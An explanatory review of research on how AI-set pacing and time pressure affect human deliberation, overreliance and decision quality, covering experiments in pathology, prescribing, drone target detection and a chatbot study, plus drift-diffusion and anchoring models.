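# How AI-paced information delivery affects human deliberation and decision quality

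## What does it mean for an AI system to set the pace of human decisions?

AI systems increasingly control the timing of information as well as its content. Hospital software flags a scan, a bank's software flags a payment, or a chatbot answers a question, and a person then accepts, changes or discards the output. The software determines when each output appears, how soon the next one follows and how long the person has to respond. Researchers want to know whether that pace leaves people less able to think about the outputs, and whether their decisions get worse as a result.

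Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, put 28 pathology experts in roughly this position. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. The estimate matters because some molecular tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA (25% for direct DNA sequencing). The experts did this once on their own and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen (61% in one sample), though they still had to enter their own figure. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

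The countdown is a deadline, the most obvious way for a system to set pace. The same software could also set pace through the order and speed of its replies. It could show the 61% before the expert has studied the tissue, hold it back until the expert has committed to a figure, or make the expert wait for it by increasing latency, the delay between a request and the first visible part of the reply. It could interrupt the expert halfway through one slide with an alert about another. Or it could raise the arrival rate by sending more slides per hour, while leaving each one untimed.

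Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' real time pressure comes from the volume of specimens, and that people may react differently to a countdown. A countdown sets the same time limit for every slide, while a backlog lets the pathologist choose which slides to hurry, and a sensible pathologist will hurry the easy ones. Results about countdowns may therefore not apply to backlogs.

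Work is machine-paced when the system sets when each item arrives or expires, and self-paced when the person does. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a clear machine-paced task. When a gauge in a simulated cockpit entered its red zone, the person had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge returned to normal. Reading the untimed half of the pathology images was self-paced. Many real jobs are mixed, because no single case has a time limit but someone else fills the queue.

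Deliberation here means the effortful weighing of evidence and alternatives before committing to a decision. Decision quality means how well the final decision matches a known answer or meets an agreed standard, regardless of how it felt or how long it took. The choice of standard can change whether the AI appears to help. In the pathology experiment, the AI reduced the average error of the estimates from about 14.4 percentage points to about 12.0 (averaging the timed and untimed images). But experts also switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches turned a right answer into a wrong one, while 29 turned a wrong answer into a right one.

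### Reliance and its errors

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. The distinction is especially relevant to pace because a person with ten seconds left to decide may follow a system they don't much trust.

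Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong or inferior, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace these terms to an older distinction in automation research between misuse and disuse. Overreliance gets more attention, but if a study measures only overreliance, a participant who ignores the AI altogether gets a perfect score.

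Automation bias is a narrower idea, because it includes an account of why the error happened. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, gives the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alarm or recommendation.

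In Skitka's cockpit experiment, eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, and half the students had a monitoring aid that prompted them. The aid failed to prompt them for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

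*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found the same two errors in a task closer to real work. The study gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios each, and every scenario included one medicine that the patient should not have had. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. When the software flagged it, they prescribed it anyway in 8.3%, which is underreliance. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

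People can make a commission error, which means following wrong advice, even after checking the relevant information, so the error alone doesn't show how much they deliberated. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

### Measuring reliance

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that people adopt. If an AI gives 20 wrong answers and people adopt 12 of them, the rate is 60%.

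A study can compute it only if some of the AI's answers are wrong. If the AI is always right, a careful checker and a person who clicks "accept" without looking get the same score. Researchers therefore often plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy among the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

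Results also need to be separated by whether the AI's advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it did not make people measurably better at catching mistakes. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

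A person can agree with an AI without relying on it, and agreement is not in itself an error. If a person and an AI each get 80% of cases right on a yes-or-no task and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of cases (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%) even if the person never sees the AI's answers. The person will also match the AI in 20% of the cases it gets wrong, so a study could report a 20% overreliance rate under those conditions when no one had relied on the AI. The prescribing experiment needed scenarios without alerts for this reason. Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines unaided and 77.8% with the faulty software, so only the increase can be attributed to the software.

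Schemmer and colleagues deal with the problem by asking for a judgment before the advice appears as well as after it, and by setting aside every case in which the person and the AI already agreed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found them split between this method and the older one, which looks only at the final answer. For wrong AI advice, the two methods classify the outcomes like this:

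| Person's first answer | Final answer | Judged by the final answer alone | Judged by the change from the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The two methods differ in the top row. Someone who would have been wrong anyway, and whose answer the AI merely confirmed, counts as overreliant under one method but is excluded under the other. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour.

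Asking for a first judgment has drawbacks, though. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may cling to their first guess, and that much real work has no stage at which a person decides alone. Asking for a first judgment also changes the task's pace, which complicates studies of pacing.

Rosbach and colleagues used a strict version of the before-and-after method. They counted only cases in which an expert's unaided answer was right, the AI was wrong and the expert's second answer was wrong. They found the 38 cases above, about 7% of 560 AI-assisted estimates. The overreliance rate in the sense used here, the share of wrong AI answers that experts accepted, must have been higher, because the 560 include all the slides on which the AI was right.

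For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moved towards the advice as a fraction of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an expert first estimates 40% for a slide, sees the AI's estimate of 61% and settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) / (61 − 40) = 10/21, or about 0.48. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person fully adopted it. Whether the revision improved the expert's estimate depends on the true share. The expert moved closer if it is 55% but further away if it is 35%. Both of the expert's estimates are above the 25% threshold, so the revision didn't change the decision about the DNA test.

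The pathology experiment used a similar formula, which divides the distance the expert moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the AI's figure. For the example it also gives 10/21. The two formulas give different results when an expert moves away from the AI's figure. An expert who drops from 40% to 30% after seeing 61% has a weight of advice of −0.48, but scores +0.24 on the other formula because it ignores direction. The estimates were at least two weeks apart, so some of the movement was probably random variation between two readings of the same slide, which raises this score. The experts averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The countdown may have made them rely more on the AI, or it may partly have made their estimates less consistent.

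All of these measures assume that the AI and the person each give a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for chatbots, whose replies can be partly right and whose influence may spread over many turns. A user might accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and neither the overreliance rate nor the weight of advice captures this. They suggest measures such as how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft.

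### Three claims that travel together

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on medical AI and liability, treats it as established that high workload, complex tasks and time constraints make automation bias more likely. This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that pace reduces deliberation, that less deliberation makes decisions worse, and that AI strengthens one or both of these effects.

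To test whether pace reduces deliberation, researchers need to vary the pace and record what people do before they decide, such as which evidence they open and which alternatives they consider. Shorter decision times alone don't show less deliberation, since an expert who takes ten seconds to decide may have finished thinking after six. Direct records of what people do before deciding are scarce. Raees and Papangelis note that even studies that introduce methods to make people engage more with AI advice barely measure whether people engage more.

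Deliberation doesn't reliably improve decisions, because a person can think hard and still be unable to tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the possible outcomes for an AI that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no decisions. Somebody who accepts every answer is 70% accurate. Somebody who accepts 70% of the answers can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate, depending on which ones they reject. If they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, their expected accuracy is 58%, which is 12 points lower than if they had accepted everything. Deliberation helps when the AI's mistakes have a pattern that a person can spot. When they don't, and the AI performs better than the person on average, Schemmer and colleagues concede that always following the AI gives the best results.

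AI could plausibly make hurried decisions worse. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and a fast queue is one way to create that competition. Testing the claim requires comparing hurried and unhurried people, both with and without the AI. If everyone in a study has the AI, the study can show that hurried people do worse, but not that the AI contributed.

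The pathology experiment did have all four. Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points. With the AI, the error rose from 11.74 to 12.23, a smaller increase that was not statistically significant. Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases the estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (by 27.79 points on average, against 19.42), but 19 cases per condition is very few. If anything, the overall accuracy results suggest that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), and with 28 experts the test could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

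## What does time pressure do to human reasoning?

In the pathology experiment, the countdown raised the experts' average error even when they worked without AI. Psychologists have studied this effect of time pressure for decades. They have recorded how people behave differently under time limits and built mathematical models of the resulting loss of accuracy.

### How people adapt to a deadline

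Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, had 16 students choose between gambles on a computer. Each problem offered four gambles with the same four possible outcomes. The screen hid every payoff and probability behind a box, which opened only while the mouse pointer was on it. The software logged which boxes a student opened, in what order and for how long. The study therefore has a direct record of deliberation, which most research on AI advice lacks. Each student solved 40 problems, half with no time limit and half with a 15-second limit, and could win up to $9.99.

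With the time limit, students opened boxes an average of 16.7 times per problem, compared with 35.0 times without it. They worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67. They also dropped some of the less important information, since the share of their time that went to the most likely outcome rose from 37% to 40%. They seemed to switch to simpler decision rules as well, more often comparing all the gambles on a single outcome instead of studying each gamble as a whole. This change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but a related measure, how unevenly students divided their time between outcomes, was significant.

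Ten students did the same task with a 25-second limit. They also worked faster (0.56 seconds per box, against 0.65 without a limit), and there was a weak sign that they spent more of their time on the most likely outcome (33%, against 31%). They showed no sign of changing their decision rule. Payne and colleagues suggested that people adapt in a fixed order, first speeding up, then dropping information, and switching rules only when the deadline is severe. This order is a hypothesis from comparing two small studies, neither of which gave the same student both deadlines.

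Some later evidence suggests that speeding up and dropping information are alternatives that different people prefer, rather than successive stages. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe an experiment in which the more people sped up, the less information they tended to drop. They also describe an experiment in which one subgroup accounted for every missed deadline, so some people may ignore the deadline.

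Switching to a simpler rule doesn't have to make decisions worse. When time is short, it is better to compare every option on one important feature than to evaluate only a couple of them fully. Payne and colleagues simulated ten decision rules on randomly generated problems. The most thorough rule multiplies every feature of every option by its importance and adds up the results. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, discards every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important feature, then repeats this with the next feature until one option remains. On a scale where 0 is a random pick and 1 is the thorough rule with unlimited time, elimination by aspects scored 0.69 without a time limit. When the simulation stopped each rule after 50 mental operations, the thorough rule's score fell to 0.2 on one type of problem, while elimination by aspects still scored 0.56.

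The students' own scores on a similar scale fell from 0.62 to 0.48 with the 15-second limit, but nearly all of that loss came in the first half of the session, and by the second half they did about as well with the limit as without it. With a 25-second limit, there was no significant overall loss. Pachur (2022) cites later studies in which people under time pressure also relied more on rules that ignore some of the information, so the evidence for a shift to simpler rules is not limited to these 26 students. Their recovery with practice is harder to generalise, because the screen showed everything they needed in a grid and the deadline never varied within a study.

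### Reasoning problems under a deadline

*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) tested a task that requires more reasoning than choosing a gamble, which mostly involves collecting and comparing numbers. Each puzzle in the task, Raven's matrices, is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker works out the rules that govern the grid and picks the missing figure from eight candidates. Gonthier randomly assigned 295 students to work on 18 of these puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. He chose the 20-minute limit because almost everyone finishes within that time anyway.

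Even the generous 20-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations compared with the untimed group. The 10-minute limit lowered it by 0.59, although the difference between the two limits could have been due to chance. Students rarely ran out of time, but they hurried more than they needed to. The 20-minute group reached all but 0.22% of the puzzles and took 10.1 minutes on average, while the untimed group took 11.9. Under both limits, students sped up from the first puzzle.

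Gonthier suggests two reasons. A visible countdown may have made students anxious about time, and students who had never taken the test couldn't know how long the later puzzles would take, so it made sense to save time early. Both reasons apply to someone working through a queue of AI outputs of unknown length, so a clock could affect people even when it leaves them enough time.

The students also said they less often worked out the missing figure before looking at the answer choices, which is the more effective strategy. They didn't report checking each choice in turn, the usual shortcut, any more often, so Gonthier concludes that they mostly guessed more. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did without a time limit.

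Time limits affected the most able students' speed most. These students slowed down a great deal on the hardest puzzles when they had no limit, but mostly stopped doing so when they had 10 minutes. But their accuracy didn't fall more than other students' did. Gonthier attributes this to diminishing returns from spending a very long time on hard puzzles.

A shorter deadline on single problems can change the kind of mistake people make. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from their premises, either in the standard way or within ten seconds. People doing such tasks are prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable. For example, "all birds lay eggs; ducks lay eggs; therefore ducks are birds" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises would be just as true if ducks were reptiles. The ten-second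 limit substantially increased belief bias and substantially reduced the number of logically correct judgments.

### Fast and slow thinking

Evans and Curtis-Holmes had predicted this from dual-process theory. In the version Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, fast, autonomous processes (Type 1) produce a default answer, which stands unless a second kind of reasoning (Type 2) overrides it. Type 2 reasoning supports hypothetical thinking and depends heavily on working memory. On this account, ten seconds is often too short for it to replace a believable answer with a logical one.

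Psychologists dispute whether people judge by belief first and analyze the logic only later. *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) collects several findings that don't fit this sequence. Evans, Handley and Bacon, in *Reasoning under time pressure*, studied "if … then" inferences and found that people draw fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieve, but according to Schubert and colleagues, less time didn't strengthen that effect. In a second study they cite, people with more time sometimes relied more on belief. In a third, people who were asked to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable did worse when logic and belief conflicted. If logical analysis were always the slower process, it shouldn't interfere with a quick judgment of believability.

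Belief bias can also mean either that people get worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or that they just accept believable conclusions more readily, valid or not. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, separated the two statistically. Believability affected people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments when these were complex, but that effect disappeared under time pressure. The extra belief bias that Evans and Curtis-Holmes found may therefore come partly from hurried people accepting believable conclusions more readily.

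Researchers can test whether intuition comes first and deliberation then produces the logical answer by asking for two answers to the same problem. Bago and De Neys (2016) designed four experiments in which people answered immediately and then had extra time before a final answer. If deliberation produces logical answers, most of them should appear only at the second stage. Schubert and colleagues cite evidence that more intelligent people are more likely to give the logical answer as their first, intuitive response, which suggests that some people don't need the second stage. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* argues that belief bias doesn't require two separate reasoning processes.

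Even if these objections are right, people under a tight deadline are still more likely to give the first answer that comes to mind. Whether that answer is biased depends on the person and the problem. When an AI has already displayed its answer, that answer may well come to mind first.

### The drift-diffusion model

Deciding sooner means deciding on less evidence, which reduces accuracy. This is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. The drift-diffusion model describes it mathematically without assuming two kinds of thinking. Suppose a pathologist has to decide whether a slide contains more or less than 25% tumour cells. Each glance at the tissue gives a little evidence, some of it misleading, and the pathologist keeps a running total. On average the total drifts towards the correct answer, but noise makes it wander. When it reaches an upper or lower bound, the pathologist gives the corresponding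 answer.

Gonthier describes time pressure as lowering the bound, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding. People with a lower bound decide sooner, but random noise is more likely to push the accumulated evidence to the bound for the wrong choice first.

Let v be the drift (how strongly the evidence favours the correct answer), and set the amount of noise to 1. Put the bound for the correct answer at +a and the bound for the wrong answer at −a, and let z be the starting point. The chance of a correct decision is:

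P(correct) = (1 − exp(−2v(z + a))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

With v = 1, a = 1 and no advice (z = 0), this gives an accuracy of 0.865 / 0.982, or 88%. Lowering the bound to a = 0.5 cuts accuracy to 73% and the average decision time by about 70%. Raising it to a = 2 increases accuracy to 98%, but decisions take about two and a half times as long as with a = 1.

The model also provides another possible explanation for one of Gonthier's findings. He found that students under time pressure were less accurate than untimed students even on answers that took the same time, and he inferred that time pressure harms thinking in ways that go beyond speed. In the simplest form of the model, with no head start for either answer, accuracy depends on the bound and not on how long a particular answer took, so a lower bound alone would produce the same result.

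The model can represent AI advice as a head start towards the AI's answer. Suppose the head start is 0.3, so that z = +0.3 when the advice is right and −0.3 when it is wrong. The table illustrates the resulting accuracy with v = 1, using invented values rather than data.

| | Unhurried (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) | Loss from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| Right advice | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
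| Wrong advice | 77% | 38% | 39 points |

The model predicts that time pressure does the most harm when the AI is wrong. The head start is the same size in both columns, but it covers a larger share of the distance when the bound is low. With wrong advice, an unhurried person has to travel 0.7 to reach the wrong answer and 1.3 to reach the right one. A hurried person has to travel only 0.2 to the wrong answer and 0.8 to the right one, so a little noise is enough to carry them to the wrong answer.

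Overall accuracy could hide this. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the unhurried person gets about 91% of cases right and the hurried person about 81%, a loss of 9 points before rounding. Without advice, the loss was 15 points. Advice would reduce the average accuracy lost to hurry but concentrate the remaining loss in the cases where the AI is wrong. The pathology experiment was too small to settle whether this happens in practice.

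### Anchoring

Psychologists have a verbal version of the same idea, anchoring with insufficient adjustment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. A person who has just seen a number starts from it, adjusts away from it and stops too soon. A pathologist who sees the AI's estimate of 61% might think the tissue looks sparser than that, revise downwards and stop at 50%, when a longer look would have led to 40%. The AI's estimate corresponds to the starting point in the drift-diffusion model, the adjustment to the accumulating evidence, and stopping too soon to a low bound. Both versions imply that hurried people should end up closer to the AI's answer.

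This form of the model covers choices between two answers, while anchoring usually concerns numerical estimates. An anchor could also change how a person reads the evidence. After reading 61%, the pathologist might look for tumour cells and notice more of them. In the model, this would change the drift rather than the starting point.

That alternative leads to a different prediction. Suppose there is no head start, but right advice raises the drift from 1 to 1.3 and wrong advice lowers it to 0.7. Lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 then reduces accuracy from 93% to 79% when the advice is right and from 80% to 67% when it is wrong. With these values, which are also invented, hurry reduces accuracy by almost the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong. An experiment on AI advice could distinguish the two accounts by reporting the effect of hurry separately for right and wrong advice.

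### When less time does no harm

Some deadlines seem to improve decisions. Maule and Summers cite experiments in which time pressure reduced framing effects, where trivial changes in wording change what people choose. In other experiments, time pressure weakened people's excessive preference for the compromise option in a set. A deadline can also get people to choose when having many options would otherwise lead them to put it off.

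Dropping information is harmless, or even useful, if people drop the right things. Maule and Summers describe one study in which people under time pressure focused on negative information and another in which they focused on positive information. They attribute the contradiction to which kind was more important in each task. If so, hurried people can often recognise what is important. Doing so is easier in a laboratory task with a few labelled features than in a long AI-generated report, where the detail that reveals an error may not look important.

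Taking longer to choose can also lead to worse results if the value of a good choice shrinks while the person is still thinking. *When time is money* reports that, in experiments on this situation, people had lower expected earnings when their goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort.

Even without a time limit, people who take longer don't necessarily do better. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) gave Raven's matrices to 230 people and found that, overall, slower answers were less likely to be correct. This correlation probably arises because people spend longer on puzzles they find difficult. It doesn't mean that hurrying them would help, and in Gonthier's experiment, which varied the time limit, accuracy fell when people had less time.

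In the drift-diffusion model, extra time is wasted when a person can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a task. The drift is then zero, and without advice their accuracy is 50% however long they take. If they misunderstand the task and the evidence they gather favors the wrong answer, the drift is negative and extra time makes them less accurate. With a drift of v = −1 and no advice, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 lowers accuracy from 27% to 12%.

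## Do hurried people rely more on AI advice?

If hurried people settle for the first answer that comes to mind, they should follow a machine more often when its answer is already on the screen. Aviation psychologists tested this with simple automated aids long before anyone tested it with chatbots. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid that gave its own diagnosis. They varied the aid's reliability and how much time people had to evaluate its recommendations.

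Hurried people depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and machine when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid was unreliable. For example, suppose someone working alone gets 80% of images right. Always deferring to an aid that is right 95% of the time raises their accuracy to 95%, while always deferring to one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 60%.

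A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), describes how people used the reliable aid in the earlier work. People with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and were less accurate than the aid would have been alone, while hurried people complied and matched or beat it. Rice and colleagues therefore saw time pressure as a possible way to reduce underreliance. But the follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that hurrying people helps mainly with the difficult ones. This makes sense, since people who can easily see a target themselves gain little from complying.

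Compliance can also become a habit. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some students were hurried in both sessions, some in neither and some in only one. Those who started out hurried did just as well in the second session whether or not the time pressure continued. They had learned that complying worked, and they kept doing it when they had time to overrule the aid. This habit helped because the aid was so reliable, but it would be harmful if the aid's accuracy later dropped.

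Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied software that helped only when people called on it. Participants planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end to put them under pressure. Under pressure, they called on the software significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. More frequent calls don't necessarily mean that participants checked the results less carefully. The pressure also came late in the session, so they may have called on the software more partly because they had learned to use it.

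### Prescribing for fictional patients

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. In one puzzle, the alien had migraine, thirst, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure called for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers were the best choice and earned a full point. Vitamins also satisfied the rules but addressed fewer symptoms, so they earned half a point.

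The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short explanation naming the symptom that participants had to work out. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant adopted.

One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's advice before making a judgment, and a third made a judgment first and could revise it after seeing the advice. For a fourth group, the software picked one of these arrangements at random for each puzzle. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole shift and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. At zero the countdown turned red and ran into negative numbers, but they could still answer. The other participants saw no timers, but they also had some reason to hurry,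 because they were supposed to treat as many aliens as possible in a fixed period and the best performer in each group won a bonus.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that the timers would increase overreliance when the advice came first. Overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

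The design may have hidden a larger effect. People who began without timers answered significantly faster in their second untimed shift, after a timed one, than in their first, and they performed much as they did with the timers on. Like the students with the 95% reliable aid, they kept their hurried habits after the time pressure ended. Many people in the untimed shifts were therefore still working as if they were timed, which would shrink any difference between the two conditions.

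In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 people one 20-minute session each, either with timers throughout or with no timers. The table shows the average results.

| Type of help | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
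| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Judgment first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

This time, overreliance rose as predicted when the advice came first, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). Yet the average score in that group fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were wrong or inferior, so people adopted roughly seven more poor recommendations per 100 puzzles. Half of the poor recommendations were inferior rather than wrong, and these still earned half a point.

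The overreliance figure probably includes some sensible behaviour. Swaroop and colleagues added the inferior medicines because participants could easily verify that they worked. A hurried participant might check the AI's suggestion against the rules, see that it works and accept it without looking for a better one. That participant has deliberated and reasonably traded some quality for speed, but counts as overreliant just like someone who accepts a wrong medicine without checking it.

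Some of the increase may not reflect reliance, because the measure uses only final answers. Participants without AI made more mistakes with the timers on, so participants in the advice-first group probably also made more mistakes of their own, some of which happened to match the AI's.

Hurry didn't increase overreliance in every group either. In the random mix, overreliance fell slightly. Without timers, people who got advice first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who got it first every time (p = 0.001), an effect known as scarcity. With timers, this difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance, so scarcity couldn't raise it further. They add that some scarcity effect might remain under milder time pressure.

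People who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. Swaroop and colleagues classified people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second. Under time pressure, only the less reliant people outscored both the AI and the people who worked without it. Time pressure therefore didn't make everyone defer to the AI. None of the personality traits the researchers measured significantly predicted who would overrely.

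These results may not carry over to emergency rooms, which Swaroop and colleagues give as an example of time-pressured work. Participants in the experiments had everything they needed on the screen, and their mistakes harmed no one. A doctor also draws on knowledge that isn't on the screen and often can't check a recommendation against a short list of rules.

### A chatbot that people could ignore

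In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied advice that people had to ask for. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents.

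The survey page included a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could consult it as much as they liked and type in any answer they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation.

Study 1 had 359 participants and no time limit. The 121 people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot (77.0% against 65.3%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

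Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is good evidence that the wrong answers misled people. But the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. It also doesn't directly measure scrutiny, since someone may read the explanation carefully and find it convincing.

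Study 2 added time pressure. All 485 participants had the chatbot for every problem except one, which Shaw and Nave placed at random to test unaided performance. A randomly chosen 228 participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the other 257 had no limit. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided problem and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the problems with the chatbot.

People with a time limit opened the chatbot about as often as those without one (on 49.9% of problems, against 53.9%), although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people rely on it more. Those who opened it followed wrong answers at nearly the same rate with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but followed correct answers less often (67.4%, against 80.3%). Hurried people may have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p =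 0.102).

Some commentary on the study nevertheless says that time pressure increased surrender to the AI. This reading has a basis in the preprint. Shaw and Nave combined all their studies and looked at the cases in which people opened the chat and got a wrong answer. They report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). But these are the odds of adopting the wrong answer as opposed to rejecting it and finding the correct one. The shares behind them, some of which follow from the rounded changes that Shaw and Nave give, look like this:

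| After a wrong answer from the chatbot | No time limit or incentives | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

People adopted about four of the chatbot's wrong answers for every one they corrected when they had no time limit, and about 13 when they had one. The ratio rose mainly because successful corrections became rare, while adoption rose by only about four points. Time pressure clearly made people less successful at correcting the chatbot, but the study doesn't establish that it made them follow the chatbot more.

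Timeouts make the comparison less certain. Shaw and Nave scored a problem as wrong if the 30 seconds ran out, so part of the loss in accuracy comes from people who hadn't finished. If a timeout also counted as not following the chatbot, people followed it in more than 72.3% of the cases they completed. For example, if one case in ten timed out, the rate among completed answers would be about 80%. That would explain why the combined analysis gives 80% for the same hurried participants, although this is a guess about how the two analyses differ. Time pressure could therefore have slightly increased how often people followed the chatbot.

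Shaw and Nave also conclude that the chatbot protected people from time pressure when it was right, but on average it didn't. In the combined data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, and by 11.3 points when it was wrong. The protection appears only among people who used the chatbot at least twice. When it was right, time pressure reduced their accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3%, compared with a drop from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who used it once or never. But participants' own behavior determined which group they were in, and frequent users reported more trust in AI and less enjoyment of effortful thinking. The groups may therefore have coped with the deadline differently for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

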